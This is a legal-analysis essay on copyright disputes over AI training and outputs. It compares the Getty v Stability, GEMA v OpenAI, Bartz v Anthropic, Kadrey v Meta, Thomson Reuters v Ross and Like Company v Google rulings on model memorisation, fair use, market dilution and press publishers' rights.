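Stability argued that an "article" must be a physical object, which downloaded weights are not. The judge disagreed, since British law counts electronic storage in any medium as copying. But she accepted Stability's second argument, that an infringing copy must contain a copy. She relied on an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, in which a computer's memory chip counted as an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. An article that had never contained a copy could not be an infringing copy. Similarly, if a student illegally photocopies a textbook and then writes an essay from it, the photocopy is infringing, but the essay isn't an infringing copy.

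On the expert evidence, the judge found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained a photograph. Training changes the weights, but the final weights are, in her words, "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Taylor Wessing quotes her comparison of sizes, in which the training images took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes. The weights are therefore roughly 64,000 times smaller. This is a very good reason to think that a model cannot hold all of its training images, but it is little evidence about whether it holds a few of them. The judge accepted that models can memorise images, particularly those that appear many times in the training data, and noted that she had no evidence of this for any of the photographs in the case.

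Getty succeeded in part on trade marks. Early versions of Stable Diffusion (1.x and 2.x) had produced a small number of pictures with marks resembling Getty's watermarks, the faint logos that the agency prints across its preview images. New Law Journal's *AI copyright clash* mentions the watermarks of Getty's subsidiary iStock. A model could learn to draw such a logo because it appeared on so many training images, and this is the nearest thing to memorisation in the case. But trade mark infringement depends on whether the sign on the picture resembles a protected one, not on whether the model stores anything, so Getty could succeed on resemblance while it failed on storage.

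The judge allowed Getty to appeal on copyright but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending.

The appeal could affect any model trained on British works without permission, in any country. If an infringing copy need not contain a copy of the work, importing such a model into the United Kingdom could be unlawful for anyone who knows how it was made. If the High Court was right, companies can train in a country with looser rules and sell the model in Britain, provided the weights hold no copies.

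### How far the two rulings conflict

The Freelance, a newsletter for journalists, writes that the Munich court in the Suno case directly contradicted the English court. Simmons & Simmons also sees the two courts as opposed and prefers the English view. Taylor Wessing says the courts took similar approaches but the cases differed in what was proved. That is closer to the truth, but it leaves out the difference in the law.

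| | Munich, 11 November 2025 | London, 4 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Lyrics of nine songs | Photographs |
| Evidence of memorisation | Lyrics extracted with simple prompts | None for any of the photographs |
| Question under the statute | Did OpenAI reproduce the lyrics in its models? | Is the imported model an "infringing copy"? |
| Where the training happened | Did not matter to the claim about the model | Outside the UK, so Getty dropped the training claim |
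| Result on the model | Infringing reproduction | Not an infringing copy |

The results of the two rulings are compatible, because the claimants brought different evidence. GEMA would probably have lost in Munich without the extracted lyrics, since the court inferred memorisation from the match between the lyrics and the model's answers. If Getty had shown the English judge a prompt that reliably produced one of its photographs, she could not have found that there was no evidence of memorisation. Her legal test, which depends on whether the article has ever contained a copy, would still have applied, but it might well have favoured Getty.

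The two courts differ on what would count as containing a work. The English judge treated learning patterns and storing works as alternatives, and so took the finding that the weights held patterns as a reason to conclude that they held no copies. The Munich judges thought that a model contains a lyric if its patterns are precise enough to reproduce it, whether one calls that learning or storage. An English court will have to choose between these views once a claimant brings good evidence that works can be extracted from a model. The Getty appeal may not settle the question, because Getty's argument does not depend on storage.

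### Is a memorising model a copy?

The computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann make the most influential argument that a model can contain works it learned from. Under their definition in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024), a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. A short common phrase is not a substantial portion, a pastiche is not a near-exact copy, and a sentence that could have come from anywhere does not point to a specific piece of training data.

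Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that memorisation happens during training and that a user's prompt only reveals it. OpenAI, by contrast, had said in its dispute with the *New York Times* that the newspaper got its articles out of GPT-4 only by misusing it, which implies that the copying happens when a user types a prompt. One of the newspaper's examples was a long passage about New York's taxi industry that GPT-4 reproduced with a few words changed. No prompt could have got that passage out of a model that had not learned it. US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive it, if necessary with the help of a machine. A server holding such a model seems to fit this definition. Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on whether that copy is unlawful, since fair use may excuse it.

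The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's claim by saying that a toothpick infringes too, because its length, measured in the right units and converted to binary, can be translated into the English text of today's front page. The toothpick doesn't contain the front page, since all the information comes from the person doing the measuring. Lemley and Cooper make the same point about Microsoft Word, which can produce any novel if somebody types it in. A model that outputs the lyrics of a song when given its title is different, because the user supplies a few words and the model supplies the rest.

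Lemley and Cooper nevertheless think that US courts, which have not yet faced the question, will not treat every memorised work as a copy. The text of the Copyright Act is little help, because it counts a work as fixed only if somebody put it in the object "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, this means that a pirated copy is not a copy. Courts have always ignored that reading, and Lemley and Cooper expect them to look instead at how easily someone can extract the work.

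On this test, a court would probably find that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which it readily reproduces, but not of *Sandman Slim*, from which researchers can extract very little.

The hard cases lie in between, where a model produces a passage perhaps once in a thousand tries. Lemley and Cooper describe the model as an enormous decision tree with a branch for every possible next word. If the branch that leads to the novel counts as a stored copy, the other 999 texts seem to count too. Counting every branch this way, the model would be storing more works than there are atoms in the observable universe. They conclude that such a model holds the ingredients of the book, which become a copy only when somebody combines them in the right way.

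Lemley and Cooper admit that the argument has weaknesses. The model may have a one in a thousand chance of producing the passage from the novel and a one in a hundred million chance of producing each of the other texts, and that gap exists only because the model learned the novel. The test also depends on how easily a work can be extracted, so a better extraction method could turn a lawful model into an unlawful copy without any change to its weights. They accept that a model's legal status will vary in this way. This is uncomfortable for developers, who would have to predict future research to know whether their models are legal today.

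The test would probably give the same results as the courts did in the European cases. GEMA's lawyers got the lyrics by asking OpenAI's model for them, and nobody showed that Stability's model would output any of Getty's photographs.

Wyczik criticises the Munich approach. He argues that a copy exists only when people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium, and that memorisation is an accident of training, whose purpose is to learn general patterns. He cites an estimate that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. That is about 450 megabytes for a model with a billion weights, a tiny fraction of its training data, and he infers that models cannot store entire works.

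The inference doesn't follow, because a song lyric of 2,000 characters takes up about two kilobytes, so 450 megabytes would hold more than 200,000 of them. Lemley and Cooper also point out that the estimate comes from small models trained under special conditions. Researchers have since extracted nearly whole novels from models. Even the normal-use test may not help OpenAI much on these facts, because asking a chatbot for song lyrics is not unusual.

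Wyczik's other argument is more promising. EU law lets member states permit the incidental inclusion of a work "in other material", as when a painting appears in the background of a news photograph. This exception might cover a few lyrics that end up in a model by accident. The Munich court rejected this argument because it thought the surrounding material must itself be a work, and a model is not one. Wyczik replies that the directive uses the word "material", and that the French and German versions are just as broad. He expects the point to come up in OpenAI's appeal.

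His reading of the text is persuasive, but "incidental" is harder to establish. Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that how much a model memorises depends partly on the developer's choices about data and training, and repeated copies of a text are a known cause. A company that could have removed the duplicates but didn't will find it harder to argue that the memorisation was accidental.

Some critics go further and want the law to ignore what is inside a model. Lemley and Cooper discuss an argument by Haviv and colleagues (2026) that extraction reveals little about the model, because much of the result comes from the prompt and the researcher's prior knowledge. Haviv and colleagues compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate program turns the signals into an image. Lemley and Cooper think this comparison misdescribes extraction. No separate program fills in the text,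 since the model under study generates every word, and a proper control rules out the prompt as the source.

Yet Lemley and Cooper share some of the critics' policy concerns. If the model is a copy, every download makes another copy, so companies that publish their weights would face greater liability than companies that keep them secret, for no good reason. Courts could also order the destruction of a model over a few memorised books. Courts might avoid these results by treating a copy that nobody can access as trivial, or by finding fair use, but Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule based only on the model's outputs.

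OpenAI would have lost in Munich under that rule as well, since the court found that ChatGPT's answers infringed too, but the remedy would differ. OpenAI could comply with a ban on reciting nine songs by filtering its answers, but a filter leaves the lyrics in the weights. To comply with a ban on reproducing them in the model, it would have to withdraw the model, retrain it, pay for a licence, or remove the songs from the weights, and no one yet knows how to remove them reliably.

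## Bartz, Kadrey and Thomson Reuters v. Ross: tracing lost sales to training

Developers make many copies of their training data while building a model, so the leading American rulings on AI training do not depend on whether the model itself is a copy. Anthropic, which makes Claude, admitted in court that it could not practically estimate how many copies it had made. Copying a whole book without permission infringes copyright unless the developer has a defence, usually fair use.

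Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. Under the first factor they mostly look at whether the use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. The fourth factor requires the judge to consider how sales of a novel would change if companies could freely train on it, so in principle the novelist can win even if the model never repeats any of her sentences.

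In *Richard Kadrey, et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California describes three ways training could harm that market. The model might give readers the book itself, or something very close to it. The author might lose the fee the developer would otherwise have paid for a licence to train. Or people might use the model to produce so many competing books, none of them copies, that hers sells less. Chhabria calls this third harm market dilution, and it is the clearest example of the market link.

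### Bartz v. Anthropic: bought books and pirated books

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in 2024. According to Judge William Alsup's opinion in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (Northern District of California, 2025), the company first downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In 2024 it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put the pirated and scanned copies into a central library that it planned to keep forever, and its engineers chose books from the library to train models.

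Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single use, training. Alsup treated training and the library as separate uses, and within the library he distinguished the bought books from the pirated ones.

Alsup found the training highly transformative. The authors accepted that Anthropic's filtering had kept infringing text from reaching Claude's users, but alleged that the models contained compressed copies of their books. Alsup assumed this was true and held that any such copies served the same transformative purpose, so the argument that a model stores the works it was trained on, which won GEMA its case in Munich, did not help Bartz.

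The authors had a better argument that Anthropic did not need their books, since it could have trained on other books, or on none, by paying staff writers to produce examples of good prose. Alsup also accepted this, but he held that copying only had to be reasonably necessary. A developer needs billions of words, and if it reasonably needs hundreds of thousands of books, taking any one of them is about as reasonable as taking the next. The small contribution of each book, which makes but-for causation hard for an author to prove, therefore helped to excuse the copying.

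The authors also argued that Claude would bring an explosion of works competing with theirs. Alsup assumed that they were right and still rejected the argument. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works, and said that the Copyright Act does not protect authors against competition. In tort terms, which he did not use, he assumed a but-for cause but refused to treat it as a legal cause, so better sales evidence would not have helped the authors.

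Scanning the bought books was fair use for a narrower reason, because each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for and destroyed. The pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic had kept those files even after deciding never to train on some of them, so Alsup treated building the library as a separate use with no new purpose. Lost sales were also easy to trace here, because each pirated copy replaced a book that Anthropic could have bought, and it later did buy many of them.

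Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library, but the parties settled in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, the settlement covers only past liability for pirated works. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates its approval to July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because Alsup had already held that the training was lawful, and Anthropic paid for how it had acquired the books.

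Statutory damages help explain the sum, because a copyright owner in the United States can claim them without proving lost sales. Courts normally award at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For a class of authors who owned 500,000 works, the total would be between $375 million and $75 billion. The pirated origin of the files was therefore very expensive for Anthropic, but it did not make Claude unlawful, as it would have under the origin link.

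### Kadrey v. Meta: market dilution

Chhabria ruled two days after Alsup, in the same court. Thirteen authors, among them Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences but found that publishers mostly did not hold the rights. It then downloaded pirated libraries that included at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books. Chhabria disagreed with Alsup about such downloads and judged them by their ultimate purpose, training. He thought that the loss of a few sales to AI developers could not decide the case.

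The evidence did not support the first kind of harm, because neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 tokens from any of the books. A different test might have given a different impression, since Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another of the plaintiffs, in short pieces. That probably would not have changed the result, because few people would read a book 38 words at a time instead of buying it.

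Chhabria thought the third kind of harm could be a winning argument. If a reader buys a machine-written romance novel instead of one written by a person, the machine-written novel has replaced the other even if it copies nothing from it. He thought machine-written books would probably not hurt sales of Agatha Christie but might prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He also thought news articles and gardening guides were more vulnerable than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

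Meta replied that competition counts only if the competing text itself infringes. The law professor Matthew Sag takes a similar view. The argument has some force because copyright does not protect genres, so an author who complains about a flood of romances seems to want protection for something she doesn't own. Chhabria answered that the developer has copied her book, and the Copyright Act requires judges to consider the effect of that copying. Earlier cases had usually compared one original with one later work, where a little indirect competition hardly mattered, but a language model can generate millions of works. He rejected the schoolchildren comparison for the same reason, since no pupil can produce countless books with almost no time or effort.

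Chhabria is clearly right that a model differs from a classroom in scale, but scale alone does not connect the harm to the copying. If people could flood the market just as well with a model trained without copyrighted novels, novelists would still be badly hurt, but the copying would not be the cause. Chhabria recognised this, writing that the proper comparison is with a world in which developers train language models without copyrighted books, not a world without language models.

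### How much of the loss comes from the copying

Suppose a romance writer sells 10,000 books a year before language models arrive and 7,000 a year afterwards, while nothing else changes. The figures here are invented.

| Situation | Her sales per year |
|---|---|
| No language models | 10,000 |
| Language models trained without copyrighted books | 8,800 |
| Language models trained on copyrighted books, hers included | 7,000 |
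| The same, but without her books | 7,001 |

Suppose an author has lost 3,000 sales to AI. She would have lost 1,200 of them even if no developer had copied a copyrighted book, so those losses are due to AI in general. The other 1,800 result from training on copyrighted books, but only one of those results from training on hers.

Whether she has a case depends on whether the judge compares 7,000 sales with 8,800 or with 7,001. Chhabria's "proper comparison" would let her count the 1,800 lost sales. But his list of what the plaintiffs had failed to show included how their sales would differ if developers could not copy "those books", which may refer only to the plaintiffs' own books.

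The first comparison seems the better reading. The Supreme Court has told judges to consider what would happen if the defendant's kind of conduct became widespread, and a rule that lets Meta copy one romance novel would let every developer copy all of them. The judge therefore measures the combined effect of all this copying, even if no single act of copying made a difference by itself. The writer doesn't need to trace any sentence of a model's output back to her novels.

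She still has a lot to prove. Chhabria first asked whether Llama could produce such books at all, which he thought likely but not certain. Mass Law Blog reads his opinion as requiring proof that the defendant's own model can and will produce full-length works in the same genre, that these reach the market in large numbers, and that readers choose them over the originals. She also has to show that training on copyrighted books made the model meaningfully better at writing such works.

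That last step, estimating the 8,800 in the example, is the hardest because nobody can observe the figure. An expert could compare novels by two models, one trained on copyrighted books and one not, and ask romance readers which they would buy. The models would have to be alike in every other way, and the expert would then have to turn readers' preferences into sales. The figure could also change quickly. If developers learn to get equally good novels from models trained on licensed and out-of-copyright text, it might fall to 7,100. Her claim would then shrink from 1,800 lost sales to 100, although she would be earning no more than before.

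The Kadrey plaintiffs offered almost no evidence of this kind. Neither their complaint nor their own motion mentioned dilution. One of their experts briefly referred to reports of AI-generated books flooding Amazon, without showing that any came from Llama or competed with the plaintiffs' books. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales in the period soon afterwards. This was weak evidence about the long run, but the plaintiffs had no figures to counter it. Although a defendant normally has to prove fair use, Chhabria ruled for Meta.

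The plaintiffs were also badly placed to argue market dilution, since most were well-known authors whose readers want their books in particular. On Chhabria's account, dilution should harm little-known writers in popular genres the most, and they are the least able to pay economists to prove it.

The ruling binds only those thirteen authors. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, gives the outcome as "Fair use found", which is accurate but easy to misread, because Chhabria wrote that he had not found Meta's training lawful in general and that better-prepared plaintiffs would often win. Under Alsup's ruling, the same plaintiffs would lose however good their evidence was. Neither judge's opinion binds other courts, or even the other judge, so the romance writer's chances in California may depend on which judge gets her case.

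### Thomson Reuters v. Ross: a direct competitor

A federal appeals court first ruled on fair use in AI training on 29 September 2026, in Thomson Reuters v. Ross. Westlaw is Thomson Reuters' database of court opinions. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that no longer operates, built a rival search engine that answered plain-English questions with passages from the opinions, which are not under copyright.

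Ross had to teach its system which passages answer which questions, so it hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and several passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The passage graded "great" was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

Judge Stephanos Bibas, who heard the case in the trial court, had to decide which of LegalEase's questions were copied from headnotes. He compared each question with the headnote and with the court opinion that the headnote summarised. The opinion served as a control, like the control passages in an extraction experiment. If a question closely resembled the headnote but not the opinion, the drafter had not taken the words from the opinion. He found it beyond reasonable dispute that LegalEase had copied 2,243 headnotes.

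Ross's users never saw a headnote, so Thomson Reuters could not rely on resemblance between its headnotes and Ross's outputs. It complained instead that Ross had used its editors' work to build a product that took its customers. Ross advertised the product against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms switched.

Judge Bibas refused in 2023 to decide fair use without a jury. In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, Bibas (2025) changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters. The Third Circuit agreed on appeal because, as Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the headnotes were creative enough for copyright to protect them, and Ross had used them for a "highly similar purpose" in order to compete directly with their owner.

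Ross found it hard to deny that its product served a similar purpose to Thomson Reuters's. Its lawyer conceded at the June oral argument that the two were "at some level" the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross relied on the same court's April ruling in favour of UpCodes, a website that republishes building codes. But the standards body that sued UpCodes had failed to show that the site was taking its market, and Thomson Reuters had stronger evidence of harm.

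The market evidence still has the gap that Chhabria identified in Kadrey. Ross could have paid LegalEase to write 25,000 questions directly from the court opinions, which nobody could have objected to. Ross would then have launched later or at greater cost, and some firms would presumably have switched anyway. The harm from the copying is therefore limited to the additional customers Thomson Reuters lost because of it. The gap matters less in this case because Ross's product competed directly with Thomson Reuters's, and the copied material was not mixed with millions of unrelated books.

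Ross had presented the dispute as one about the future of AI, but Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She pointed out that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned existing passages and created no new expression. The distinction matters because Alsup and Chhabria both relied on a language model's ability to write new text for many purposes when they found training transformative. Alsup had already distinguished Bibas's decision on this ground when the plaintiffs in Bartz cited it. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) adds that headnotes are less creative than novels and that Ross competed more directly with the owner of the works than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI does.

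Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, sees it as a threat to generative AI companies in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court damaged fair use and misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Copyright lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning almost immediately in pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling probably does little for a novelist who relies on dilution, because Ross set out to replace Thomson Reuters's product, while the novelist would have to show that a general-purpose chatbot had that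 effect on her books.

### Is the licensing argument circular?

Thomson Reuters also argued that Ross's copying damaged the market for licences to train AI, and Bibas agreed. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a critical post by Matthew Sag, quotes his statement that the effect on "a potential market for AI training data is enough". Mills reports that the Third Circuit went further and held that training is not fair use when a licensing market exists or is emerging. If other judges read the ruling that way, it will matter far beyond legal databases, because publishers already sell such licences. The court's short statement of its reasons is narrower and rests on the direct competition and the similar purpose.

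Ross's lawyer objected in the oral argument before the Third Circuit (2026) that counting lost licence fees as market harm would be circular. A copyright owner loses a fee only if the copier needed a licence, and the copier needed one only if the copying was not fair use, which is what the judge is trying to decide. Suppose a newspaper quotes two sentences of a novel in a review and the publisher says it would have charged $50 for them. If that $50 counts as market harm, then anyone who copies without paying harms the market. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the authors' licensing claims. Alsup assumed that a market for training licences could develop but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to it.

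The usual reply is that some licensing markets already exist. In 1994 a federal appeals court counted lost fees against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists photocopied journal articles, because publishers already sold licences for that kind of copying. Developers have also been willing to pay for books. Meta tried to negotiate licences with several major publishers, and according to the record in Bartz, another large technology company reached a deal with a major publisher.

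These deals are good evidence that books are valuable for training, but they don't show that developers owe money for them. A company may be paying partly for clean files or for books it cannot easily buy, which a developer that scans its own copies doesn't need. Only the price of permission is in dispute, and using that price to show that developers owe money is circular, because a company may pay it out of fear of a lawsuit, in which case the market depends on what people expect the law to be.

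A better reply is Chhabria's rule, which excludes lost fees for a transformative use. A judge can then avoid the circularity by deciding the purpose of the copying first. The publisher cannot count the reviewer's $50, because a review serves a different purpose from a novel. Thomson Reuters could count its lost fees, because Ross used the headnotes to build another legal research tool. The authors in California could not count theirs, because both judges had found that training a language model served a new purpose.

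On this approach the three rulings are consistent about licensing, but the argument from lost licence fees adds very little. A judge who counts those fees has already found that the copying served much the same purpose as the original, and by then the defendant is probably losing. Dilution is therefore a greater risk to generative AI companies, because it can defeat a fair use defence even when the use is transformative. Chhabria expects companies that lose on that ground to buy licences, which would create the market whose loss he refused to count as harm.

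## Like Company v. Google: answers fetched from the web and not learned in training

When a chatbot looks up a news article on the web, the article's publisher has a much easier comparison to make than a novelist who blames training for her lost sales and has to estimate what a model trained on other books would have written. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, now has such a case, C-250/25, *Like Company v. Google Ireland*, its first on generative AI. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court, delivered his Opinion on 3 November 2026. The Opinion does not bind the judges, but they often follow such advice. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reported the next day that the judges had begun deliberating and had not set a date for a judgment.

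### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which publishes free articles about Lake Balaton and earns its money from advertisements. On 21 July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake, which he said he had dreamed of doing for more than 20 years.

Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that an unknown user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, for a Hungarian summary of that site's article about Kozsó's plan. Gemini's answer described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, which would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It also included a claim that some critics feared the dolphins would not adapt. None of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since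 a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

Like Company sued in the Budapest Regional Court, alleging that between June 2023 and May 2024 Google had used its articles both to train Gemini and to answer users. It relies on the press publishers' right rather than copyright in the articles. A 2019 EU directive created that right to give publishers control over how internet services reuse their publications. Like Company complains that Gemini's answers replace visits to its website and so reduce its advertising revenue, according to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about answers.

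### Evidence of fetching, but not of training

If Gemini fetched the dolphin article, only a few steps separate the article from the answer, and Google could presumably confirm each one from its records. To test whether the article was a but-for cause of the answer, an engineer could remove it from the prompt and regenerate the answer a few dozen times.

Without such a test, the dolphin answer is weak evidence even that Gemini fetched the article. The user's question already mentioned the singer, the dolphins and the lake, so Gemini could have taken those details from it and invented the rest. A simple control would be to ask Gemini to summarize an article that never existed and see whether it answers just as confidently. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, says only that Gemini has "presumably" used the publisher's articles to answer users, and the Hungarian court will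 have to establish the facts.

Szpunar found nothing to support the publisher's claim about training. Google trained Gemini's models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, but that doesn't show that a particular Hungarian portal was included. Gemini's summary doesn't show it either, because a web search could have supplied the same text. GEMA's lawyers avoided this problem in Munich by switching off web search, but Like Company had no comparable evidence. In 2025, Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had already called the connection between the training questions and the facts "spurious at best".

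### Training and the EU exception

Szpunar therefore advises the Court not to answer the two questions about training, which he considers hypothetical. He adds that the press publishers' right covers only online uses, and that training a model is not one. He still gives his views on training in case the Court wants them, but warns that some are provisional.

Szpunar's main view is that the text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train on protected works. Cornelißen describes two limits. The first is lawful access, so a developer may not collect material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical protection. The second is the opt-out, which must be machine-readable for online material. A publisher can opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may collect, or through Google's setting, Google-Extended.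 Szpunar thinks even a sentence in a website's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

The first limit would have mattered in California, where Judge Chhabria did not treat Meta's use of pirate libraries as decisive. On Szpunar's reading of EU law, a developer who trains on an obviously pirated library cannot use the exception, however transformative the result is.

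Like Company argued that the exception did not cover Gemini because the training was not scientific research and caused economic harm. The first point is weak because the general exception Google would rely on has no research condition. Economic harm matters under the three-step test, which limits copyright exceptions in general. An exception must apply to a special case, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner. Szpunar concludes that training passes all three steps. A European novelist who wanted to argue market dilution would probably have to do so under this test, and his conclusion would weaken her case.

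An opt-out is of little use to a publisher who cannot tell whether developers respect it. Szpunar's answer is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of large models to publish a summary of their training data. But a summary of billions of pages may not mention a small site about Lake Balaton, so a similar publisher could well face the same lack of evidence as Like Company.

The Opinion treats the trained model separately from the copies that developers make before and during training. If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar's advice not to answer the training questions, it will not decide whether a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. The Munich appeal court would then have to consider the lower court's view that memorised lyrics in the weights are a reproduction without guidance from the Court of Justice.

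### When an answer infringes

Szpunar wants the Court to concentrate on the answers. He considers retrieval an online use of an article, so the press publishers' right applies to it. But the right protects only the form in which a publisher tells the news, because its purpose is to protect the investment in producing articles, not to give anyone a monopoly on facts. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a chatbot can infringe the reproduction right in two ways.

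First, the chatbot may have reached the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall or a technical block on automated copying. Retrieval involves temporary technical copies of the page, and on this approach those copies matter legally if the access was unlawful, whatever the answer contains. This is a version of the origin link, but it makes only the use of that article unlawful, not the model.

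Second, the answer may reuse the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Rewording does not automatically avoid this. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) explains that generating the text by predicting one word after another does not automatically avoid it either. If answers to related questions systematically reuse an article's expression this recognisably, the provider also infringes the separate right to make the article available to the public.

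Suppose a local paper reports that the town bridge will close on Monday for six weeks. If a chatbot gives readers those dates, they have no need to visit the paper's site, but the chatbot has taken only facts. If a columnist writes 900 words about the closure and the chatbot retells the column in the same order with the same jokes, slightly reworded, that would probably infringe. The test therefore requires both the resemblance link and the market link. A site that loses half its readers to accurate summaries of its facts has no claim under the second test, even if Gemini is clearly the but-for cause of the loss. For ordinary news, this probably excludes most of the harm that publishers complain about.

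Rijo reports that, in Szpunar's view, the publisher's one example, the dolphin answer, does not appear to meet the test either. The site has no paywall, and much of the answer was invented. Somewhat oddly, Google would have faced a greater legal risk under this test if Gemini had followed the article closely instead of inventing details such as a swimming pool. False statements may harm a publisher in other ways, but they do not copy its expression. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) is therefore right that the Opinion creates a risk for Google, although Google would probably win on this example.

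Google also argued that a publisher who puts articles online for free implicitly agrees that chatbots may reuse them, but Szpunar rejected this. Two weeks later he took a similar position in *Streamz*, a case about a Belgian law on payments to publishers and artists. He wrote in the CJEU's *Opinion of the Advocate General at the Court* (2026) that an internet service's reuse of an article the publisher has already put online is an "autonomous act" within the publisher's exclusive right. He added that the publisher must remain free to refuse reuse or allow it without payment.

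Publishers may not be able to refuse in practice. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in the *Like Company* Opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain, and he says no competition authority has found this to be true. That is a serious criticism of the Opinion as policy. A small site that gets most of its readers through Google may be unwilling to block Google's services, even if the law lets it.

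### The provider's responsibility

Either the user or the provider could be responsible for an infringing answer. An American judge who applied the version of the volitional conduct test that asks who pressed the button might well choose the user, who requested a summary of one particular article. Szpunar would make the provider responsible if the infringing uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

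Like Company can argue that reusing press articles is inherent in Gemini, because Gemini offers answers about current events and usually gets them by fetching those articles. Google can reply that fetching an article to report its facts is lawful, and that close copying of expression would have to be inherent in the service. A chatbot can answer questions about the news without such copying. Google's reply seems stronger, at least for a general-purpose chatbot. Publishers would have a much easier case against an app that advertised full retellings of paywalled newspapers.

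If Google is right about its business model, most cases will depend on its safeguards. Cornelißen notes that the Opinion does not specify which measures are enough, and suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages, and comparing the answer with the original. The comparison is much more practical for retrieval than for training. The fetched article is already in the prompt, so a program can check the answer against it before the user sees anything. A developer running the same check against its training data would have to search billions of documents. Because the answer draws directly on the fetched article, the publisher can prove infringement more easily, and the provider has less excuse for failing to prevent it.

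The second half of the test resembles negligence more than strict liability, because a provider with effective safeguards might escape responsibility for an occasional failure. It would also deal reasonably well with the two users who each receive a picture of Mickey Mouse, though only one asked for him. A provider that took no precautions would probably be responsible for either picture, but one that blocked such pictures effectively would probably not be responsible if a user worked hard to get around the block.

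### One chain of acts or two

Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, describes an exchange at the hearing in March 2026. Google's lawyers said that Hungarian law might apply to an answer but could not apply to training elsewhere. Szpunar suggested that, to decide where the damage occurred, a court might have to look at all the acts that led to the infringement. This idea, for which he cited *Acacia*, an earlier case about design rights, could have taken the case in a different direction.

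If a court could treat training and output as one chain of acts, a claimant in the EU might be able to bring training done abroad under a European country's law by pointing to answers that users received there. This question matters a great deal to claimants, as Getty found when it had to drop its training claim in London.

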